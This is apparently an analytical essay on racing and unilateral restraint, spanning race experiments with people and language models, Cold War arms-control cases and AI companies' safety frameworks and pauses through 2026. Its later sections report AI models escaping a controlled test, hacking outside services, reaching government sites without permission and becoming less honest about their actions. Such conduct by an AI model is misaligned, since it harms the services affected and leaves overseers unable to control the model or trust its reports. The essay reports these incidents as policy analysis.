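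Unlike an AI catastrophe, the setback also hits only the player who took the risk, and only if that player wins or ties, so a player can avoid it by losing. When the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe does best to fall half a step behind on purpose. Playing Safe once and Unsafe afterwards earns 16.6 points over nine rounds, with no risk of a setback, whereas two players who always choose Unsafe average 6.8 each. A company can't escape a disaster caused by superintelligence by coming second. If the game's danger were shared, players would have more reason to restrain their rivals, but they could no longer avoid the danger by losing, so it is hard to guess whether they would be more careful.

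### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the two-player race, each against another copy of itself. They compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people from the original experiment. The final column shows which piece of information best predicted a player's next choice.

| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor |
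|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Lead or deficit in the race |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last choice |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | Rival's last choice |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

Players who choose Unsafe about equally often on average can still behave very differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe almost as often as people did, but its choices had little to do with what its rival had just done, so a rival could not have influenced it much by holding back. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while people barely distinguished between maximum risks of 60% and 90%.

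People also varied much more than the model did. Pham and colleagues found eleven recurring patterns of play. The human participants showed all eleven, while the Claude Opus 5 players showed only two. In a rougher sorting into four types, about half of the human players opened aggressively and then responded to their rival, and 39% began cautiously. A company preparing for an unknown human rival would have to allow for both. It might be better able to predict a rival that relied on a language model if it knew which model the rival used and what instructions the model had received.

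Those instructions can greatly change how a model plays. Pham and colleagues added a description of the company's executive to the prompt and varied the executive's attitude to risk over six levels. Models made Unsafe choices more often with the boldest description than with the most cautious one, by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. A model's restraint in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how it would act for a user who wanted to win. Among people, attitudes to risk measured before the race were almost unrelated to how they played.

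It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. In a separate check on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 97% of answers about the rules were correct, but only 22% of answers about how a move changed the state of the race and 17% of expected payoff calculations were. The seven models in the table may be better at this, but choosing Safe or Unsafe in the required format doesn't prove that they are.

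### Advice, messages and an unintended invitation

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger set of models on one-time decisions. GPT-5.1 turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 scenarios, each built around one of six simple games. In one scenario, the defense minister of a mid-sized state must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons without knowing what a rival will do. Each tested model recommends an action to each side, and its score is the share of scenarios in which the result is best for the two sides together. The table shows six of the 15 models. In the first two columns, the best result is mutual restraint.

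| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% | 61% |

Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as game theory would recommend, racing in the dilemma and holding back in the assurance game. GPT-5.2 recommended restraint more often in the dilemma, where a rival could exploit it, than in the assurance game, where both sides wanted it. The low scores in the assurance game are more troubling for arms control, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium there and each side only has to accept some uncertainty. A leader who took advice from some of these models could end up in a race that neither side wanted.

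The models' restraint in the full scenarios depended partly on the description of what was at stake. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and left only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the models chose the equilibrium, which is mutual racing, about 91% of the time. No people played these games, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models are more or less restrained than human advisers would be.

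Cobben and colleagues also tested six of the models with prompts that added arrangements such as an exchange of non-binding messages, a binding contract, or a mediator who privately recommends an action to each side. Every arrangement improved the results on average. The mediator raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points, while contracts raised it by only 3.

However, messages and contracts made things worse in one game, Chicken, which is named after a contest between two drivers heading towards each other. Each side prefers to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. When told that the other side would swerve, the models often went straight. Crashes rose from 6% of cases to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.

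That failure matters for how a company words its promise. Suppose a rival thinks that racing alone would bring a safe victory but that a race between two would end in disaster. If the company promises unconditionally to hold back, the rival can conclude that racing is safe, and the more believable the promise is, the more reason the rival has to race. A promise to hold back only if the rival does too avoids this problem, as long as the company can still respond in time.

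### From small games to companies and states

A participant in the AI race experiment could earn a bonus of at most £5 for about 20 minutes' work, and risked losing only some of it. An AI company may have billions of dollars at stake, and its executives may believe they are risking their own lives. Sally found that, across 35 years of experiments, monetary stakes had the opposite effect from the one pure self-interest predicts, so we can't assume that larger stakes simply make people behave more like the self-interested players of theory. The percentages from these experiments are therefore not forecasts of what companies will do.

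Comparisons within an experiment probably carry over better than the percentages do. If people cooperate less when cooperation requires more trust in a stranger, there is little reason to expect the heads of rival companies to find such trust easier. Organizations may find it harder, because a participant answers to nobody, while an executive who holds back has to explain the decision to a board and to investors who may value the lead more than the executive does. But companies and governments can take months to consider a decision, consult specialists and negotiate detailed terms, which an anonymous participant with two minutes per move cannot do.

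The laboratory also makes restraint easier in one important respect, because after each round the computer told each player exactly what the other had done, at no cost and with no possibility of deception. AI companies get no such report on their rivals. Even with these reports, participants chose Unsafe more than half the time.

None of these experiments combines a race, a disaster that strikes everyone, and promises that players can repeat. In a direct test, some pairs would make no promises, some would make one before the race, and others would make a new one before every round. The test would also vary how soon players saw what their rival had actually done. If repeated promises worked only when players could see each other's choices quickly, AI companies would do better to focus on monitoring than on further announcements. Domingos and Han list commitment, monitoring and coordinated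 slowdowns among the next topics to study.

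## Unilateral restraint in past arms competition

Several times since the 1950s, a government has announced that it would stop testing a weapon, or give one up, before any treaty required it to. These cases involve rivals who deeply distrusted each other and had a great deal to lose, conditions that researchers can't reproduce in laboratory experiments.

### Osgood's plan

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood turned the idea of unilateral restraint into a strategy he called GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. He observed that the United States and the Soviet Union reliably reciprocated each other's threatening moves, and thought they might reciprocate conciliatory moves too.

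Under GRIT, one side publicly announces a conciliatory step before taking it, describes it as part of a deliberate policy, and invites the other side to respond. The rules, listed in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), require the first side to continue these steps for a considerable time, even without a response. The steps should vary in kind and become riskier only as the rival reciprocates. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), a report in Harvard's student newspaper, gives Osgood's example of withdrawing from some foreign bases. Osgood insisted that rivals would misunderstand statements until actions made their meaning clear.

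Two tit-for-tat players who have started racing keep racing because each copies the other. A GRIT player breaks this pattern by holding back several times in a row and explaining why. With the payoffs used earlier for repeated play (5, 3, 1 and 0) and a discount factor of 0.9, holding back once against a racing rival lowers a player's payoff by 1, while permanent mutual restraint from the next round on would add 18. Holding back once is therefore worth trying if the rival is at least 6% likely to respond. If the rival would respond only after the player had held back three times, the required probability rises to about 19%.

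Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 individuals and 32 groups play a prisoner's dilemma against programmed opponents. An opponent that used GRIT and announced its choices drew more cooperation than one that played tit-for-tat in silence. Either the strategy or the announcements could have caused the difference, and Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, tested the two separately with 80 people. GRIT did better than tit-for-tat, and did best with messages, but players also took advantage of it more often. In a similar experiment from 1981, a note promising cooperation unconditionally worked better than one promising it only in return, and both worked better than no note. This is some evidence against making every promise conditional, but the opponent in that experiment then cooperated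 consistently, and a real rival might not.

Small steps limit what the initiator can lose, but they are easy to imitate. Bidgood, who favors reviving GRIT between the United States and Russia, cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in the strategy ensures a rival will stay trustworthy when the stakes rise.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its nuclear tests. The United States did not follow. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), Eisenhower complained that the Soviets had just finished a test series "of unprecedented intensity" and had reserved the right to resume if the United States went ahead with a series it had already announced.

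That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to the archival history *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all hurried to carry out more tests before the talks opened on 31 October.

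The Soviets kept testing for a few days after the talks began, as Eisenhower announced on 7 November 1958. Time reported that they meant to continue until they had roughly matched that year's American and British tests. Eisenhower was now free to resume testing, as a strict tit-for-tat player would have done, but he held off. None of the three countries tested again for almost three years.

The United States gave something up by observing the moratorium, though its experts disagreed about how much. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe expected the country to be ahead in nearly all sizes of weapon by the end of 1958. The Pentagon and the weapons laboratories wanted more tests, especially of small battlefield weapons.

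Anyone could detect a large test in the atmosphere, but small underground tests were much harder to detect. American scientists calculated that a 100-kiloton bomb exploded in a huge cavity might look like half a kiloton on a seismograph. Air Force analysts also badly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes that could be confused with tests, and their work was so secret that nobody corrected the error for several years. In April 1961, the head of the CIA told President John F. Kennedy that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck."

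By then the promise had also become weaker. In his December 1959 statement on the moratorium's expiration, Eisenhower said the United States considered itself free to test but would announce any resumption in advance. The pause lasted another 20 months, partly because neither side wanted the blame for ending it. Kennedy told his advisers in August 1961 that the country should resume testing "fairly soon" but that the reaction at the United Nations was a serious problem.

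On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev's government announced that it would resume testing (the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that American intelligence knew beforehand), and it did so on 1 September. The Americans restarted underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere until the spring of 1962. A large test series takes months to prepare, so the Soviets had almost certainly been preparing theirs while still observing the moratorium. The Americans could see tests but not preparations, so they detected the breach at once but took months to match it. The two sides carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962.

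### Kennedy's pause and the treaty of 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Five days later, Khrushchev announced an end to the production of strategic bombers. Within another week, the two governments had agreed to set up a hotline. On 5 August, they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Over the following months, according to Russia Matters, the United States and the Soviet Union announced cuts in military spending, in the production of bomb material and in the number of troops facing each other in central Europe.

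In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni interpreted these months as a successful test of Osgood's theory. On his reading, small, mostly symbolic steps led to similar steps in return, and the process stopped for political reasons rather than because the Soviets had exploited it. The Soviets had begun to make their own proposals, and Washington would have had to answer them while West Germany was objecting and an election year was approaching.

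It is doubtful that Kennedy was conducting an experiment. Matthew Bunn writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that Kennedy knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, once as a copy sent from Ann Arbor, Michigan, but the listings don't show that Kennedy read it. Bunn also notes that Etzioni overlooked the initiatives that continued under Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson.

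A more serious problem is that the treaty had other causes. The United States had proposed much the same limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and the leaders were already exchanging secret messages before the speech. An article in The New York Review of Books attributes the treaty to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to reduce the cost of the arms race. Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China, which was developing its own bomb. He called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt, so it probably helped, but it may only have sped up an agreement that was already within reach.

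Kennedy also gave up little. Etzioni acknowledged that the United States had recently completed a large round of tests and would need a year or more to analyze the results. Underground testing continued under the treaty and became routine. The three original signatories never tested in the atmosphere again, but France and China refused to sign and together carried out dozens of atmospheric tests.

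### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, promising to destroy the American stockpile and to limit research to defense. The military finished destroying the stockpile by 1973. Nixon's advisers thought the weapons were slow, hard to control and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. They also worried that American research would help poorer countries build a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

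The Soviet Union formally reciprocated by joining the United States and Britain in sponsoring the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The convention prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but it has no system of inspections. Soon after signing it, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization that concealed an enormous weapons program. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a violation, but they learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

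After Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could easily check on the other, because a laboratory developing vaccines looks much like one developing weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. When the United States discovered the Soviet program, it did not rebuild its own arsenal. American restraint therefore did not depend on Soviet restraint, so the announcement is poor evidence about conditional promises.

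### Bush and Gorbachev in 1991

President George H. W. Bush announced much larger cuts on 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow. The United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012) describes crews driving their bombers away from the alert areas the next morning. By the end of the day, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert.

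Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, announced similar measures on 5 October, and Bush and Yeltsin each added more in January 1992. The American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994. Koch (2018) calls this the largest numerical reduction in so short a time in the country's nuclear history. Bush had told Gorbachev of the American plan only hours before announcing it, and Koch notes that most of its measures did not depend on a Soviet reply.

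Bush was giving up weapons he no longer wanted, so this is not as clear a success for GRIT as it looks. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms* quoted his defense secretary, Dick Cheney, as saying that short-range nuclear weapons no longer had any military value. Washington was more worried that the Kremlin might lose control of thousands of Soviet nuclear shells. It is also debatable who went first. Bush's measures adopted proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

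Satellites could show that bombers had left their alert areas, but no inspectors counted the warheads each side said it was destroying. American officials have since accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. Neither country signed anything that would keep it from reversing course. Bush removed nuclear cruise missiles from submarines, but the United States is now developing a new one for them.

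### The anti-satellite pledge of 2022

In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. On 18 April 2022, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up to hit their target. A news story republished by the Aerospace Corporation, *US pledges no destructive ASAT missile tests, urges international norm* (2022), called the promise "novel if narrow." The pledge leaves the United States free to keep such missiles, to test them without hitting anything, and to develop other anti-satellite weapons, such as lasers.

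The United States gave up very little by making the pledge. The Secure World Foundation, a research organization that supported it, said the pledge made explicit what had been American policy since 2008 (*Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing*, SatNews, 2022). The Defense Department strongly backed the pledge because debris endangers the satellites that American forces rely on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* argues that such tests are of little use to anyone. A breach would be very hard to hide, since many countries track debris in orbit.

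Panda and Silverstein (2022), in *The U.S. Moratorium on Anti-Satellite Missile Tests Is a Welcome Shift*, saw the U.S. pledge not to conduct destructive tests of these missiles as a way to build an international norm. Canada joined in May 2022, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had joined by October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). A later briefing, *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, counts 37 countries that have joined the United States and urges Washington to keep its promise. But China, India and Russia, the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite with such a missile, have not joined. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a United Nations resolution calling on states to make the same commitment. China and Russia voted against it, and India abstained.

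No country conducted such a test in the three years after the pledge, but there had been only four in the previous fifteen. At that rate, three years without a test would occur about 45% of the time even if the pledge had no effect. The pledge may matter more for countries that could develop these missiles later, such as Japan, than for those that already have them.

### Comparing the cases

| Announced restraint | Could rivals see a breach? | Military value forgone | Outcome |
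|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear tests, 1958 | Large tests yes, small underground tests often not | Moderate, but disputed | Lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Low to moderate, since underground tests continued | Treaty within two months, still in force; France and China stayed out |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Rarely | Low for the United States | United States disarmed; Soviet Union signed a treaty and cheated |
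| Short-range nuclear weapons and bomber alerts, 1991 | Bombers yes, stored warheads mostly not | Low | Large, fast cuts by both sides; dispute over Russian compliance |
| Destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Yes | Very low | 37 other countries joined, but not China, India or Russia |

Of the five cases, the 1958 moratorium required the most of its participants, and it is the only one that ended in an open breach. The clearest secret cheating occurred where rivals were least able to observe each other. Both observations fit the theory, though five cases are too few to establish a rule.

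### Why rivals resist inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. In their model, one state can arm secretly while another watches it and can respond with force or with weapons of its own. A deal without inspections is possible only if

δ[a + (1 − a)m]S ≥ δaG − k.

Here a is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and m is the chance that the rival detects a failed round. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict, G is what the cheat gains from being armed, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. With δ = 0.95, S = 3, G = 12 and k = 0.3, the rival has to detect at least 22% of failed rounds if a is 10%, but 62% if a is 20%, so it has to watch a state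 more closely if that state can arm faster.

Inspections raise m, and if they revealed nothing else, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible. But they can also make conflict more attractive to the state that sends the inspectors. In the same example, with a at 10%, suppose lasting peace is worth 20 to the two sides together and conflict is worth 12 to the inspecting state. If its inspectors learned enough to raise the value of conflict to that state above about 14, no deal would be possible.

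Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three different settings. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted the inspections that wider limits would have required, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, yet it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. American officials took this as a sign of guilt. Saddam feared that inspectors would help his enemies overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

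The same fear helped prevent a complete nuclear test ban. American officials at first wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. According to Burr and Montford, Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

Better inspection methods can sometimes detect banned weapons without exposing other military secrets. In negotiating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The two sides settled on more limited inspections, including a sensor at a Soviet factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of other missiles.

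The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections would have prevented. Some negotiations fail because one side doesn't want an agreement. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista (1990) used declassified American documents to study the disarmament talks of 1955, when the two sides had come close to agreeing on the main terms. He concluded that the United States did not want a treaty at the time, so the game was Deadlock. Osgood's strategy could not have helped there, because it is meant to correct mistaken fears.

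### What leaders choose to give up

Governments tend to renounce weapons they can do without. Nixon doubted the usefulness of biological weapons, Cheney saw no value in nuclear artillery, and the United States had not destroyed a satellite for 14 years before it promised not to. If leaders mainly renounce weapons they have little interest in pursuing, a record of kept promises can't show that the promises caused the restraint. Nor can it show that a rival would respond in the same way if the weapon were decisive. An AI company that stopped training its most advanced model would give up what it was competing to build, and none of these governments did anything comparable.

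A rival may also show restraint for reasons unrelated to the promise. Gorbachev had wanted many of Bush's cuts for years, so his quick agreement doesn't prove that Bush's announcement changed his mind. Historians would need to know what each government would have done without the promise to separate its effect from that of changing interests. Declassified records help most when they reveal disagreement within a government. In April 1963, for example, the American military chiefs argued that only nuclear tests in every environment could preserve the country's superiority, which suggests that they, if not Kennedy, saw his pause in atmospheric testing as a real sacrifice.

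Cases of unilateral restraint are more likely to become famous if another country responded, but some get no response. In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He publicly extended the halt several times, despite some military disadvantage. The United States kept testing throughout, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987.

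## What AI companies have promised and what they did

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to protect model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024, when the White House reviewed progress in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). A company could keep all eight promises and still develop AI as fast as it liked, so rivals could learn almost nothing from its signature about whether it would hold back in a race.

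In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on these promises. They turned the promises into a detailed checklist and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it said. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. The method measures what companies disclose, so a company that guards its weights carefully but publishes nothing about it gets no credit, and a company could score well by publishing a good policy that it ignores.

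At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu AI, made a promise that could limit how fast they develop AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework, define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. But each company sets its own level, decides whether a model has reached it, and reports on its own compliance. OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) begins its account of how the company manages frontier risk with a framework published five months before the Seoul summit.

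That document, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, sets two thresholds. A model with High capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, and the company's top management can reject the advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the common features of such frameworks.

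### How Anthropic's promise to stop changed

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised not to train or release more dangerous models until it had the safeguards to match. In February 2025, its safety team warned that a model about to go on sale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help people make biological weapons. Amodei ordered more tests, although rivals were preparing releases of their own and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. The tests took almost a week and were reassuring, and Anthropic released the model a few days late, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

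Three months later, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of dropping an early promise. In 2023, Anthropic had said that it would define its fourth safety level before any model reached the third. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated, that it had changed the system in October 2024, and that its current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level. The change was in a public document, but Anthropic's main summary of revisions didn't mention it, so a rival would have had to compare versions line by line to work out what Anthropic had promised.

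Anthropic made a much bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone, and that it made little sense for Anthropic to make such commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would publish regular risk reports and at least match its competitors' safety efforts. It would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Chris Painter of METR called the change understandable but thought it showed that ways of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without ever causing alarm.

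Asking only the leader to wait has some logic, since in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium the leader holds back while the follower catches up. But if two companies adopt this rule and each thinks the other is slightly ahead, neither has to delay, however dangerous both consider the race.

### What the frameworks say about rivals

OpenAI announced a revised framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the company can now adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not rise. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind made its adoption of some protections depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Before the 2026 revision, Anthropic's policy also allowed the company to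 lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without such safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic said it would also openly acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

All three provisions let a company relax its precautions when a rival is careless, but none requires it to slow down when a rival does. A tit-for-tat player does both, and restraint is worthwhile for the other side because the player returns it. A company reading these frameworks would be deterred somewhat from carelessness, since it might lead others to be careless too, but the company could not count on rivals to slow down if it slowed down first.

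### The summer of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that it was handing more and more of its AI development to AI systems. The company called for a coordinated pause that rivals could verify. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that such a pause would require three things that did not exist: ways to confirm that rivals had stopped, an agreed definition of "too fast", and a body with the standing to call a halt.

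The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that Anthropic could act alone to keep the frontier from advancing. The company with the best model could stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have access to it. Howard doesn't want AI to slow down, but he argued that a company that says it wants a slowdown should be willing to act first.

The following month, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination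 mechanisms."

Schulman's wording is suitably modest, since the statement made it common knowledge that many senior people at rival companies would publicly admit the need for a way to slow down, but no company promised to use one. The signatories also disagreed among themselves. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic.

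That same month, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

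OpenAI gave two reasons: the escape, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Its framework requires safeguards during development at that threshold, so a written promise may have helped to slow the company down, although the escape alone might have been enough. OpenAI estimated that monitoring, one of the new precautions, required about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

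In August, Altman did not make the pause depend on what rivals did. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reported that he would keep working on safety independently while supporting common standards. The business news site PYMNTS headlined its story *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

### Nine hours in September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time. He thought an extra year or two with current models, however, could greatly reduce the danger.

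Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would coordinate on standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He specified that pacing did not mean halting training. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first step only.

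*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, who had stayed out of earlier industry appeals to slow down, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, and that Altman agreed an hour and a half later. Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

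These statements were nearly ideal for creating common knowledge, since each executive was replying in public to the same text, but the executives agreed on little. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk had proposed no policy. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argued that Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to let others monitor it, and that any actual slowdown depended on somebody else.

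David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made a similar point more aggressively. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know they were again trying to shape regulation in their own favor, or staging an election-season stunt. Whatever his motives, Sacks was asking for a costly signal, meaning an action the companies would be unlikely to take unless they were sincere.

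### A second pause, a withdrawn model and an accord

Eight days later, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot, and another model monitoring it had detected this. OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without permission. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described the pause as the company's second in three months.

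OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent, but it was also less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking. OpenAI gave up a release, though perhaps not a very valuable one. Altman described the decision on television as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

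In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed that Anthropic, which he thought had the best model at the time, reciprocate by releasing no new top-level model until about the end of the year unless a rival caught up. This would have tested conditional restraint, with a visible action, a deadline and a stated exception. There is no public sign that Anthropic agreed.

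The next day, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists the accord's four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by independent board members. None of them limits how fast anyone develops AI. President Trump called the accord "morally binding." Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary.

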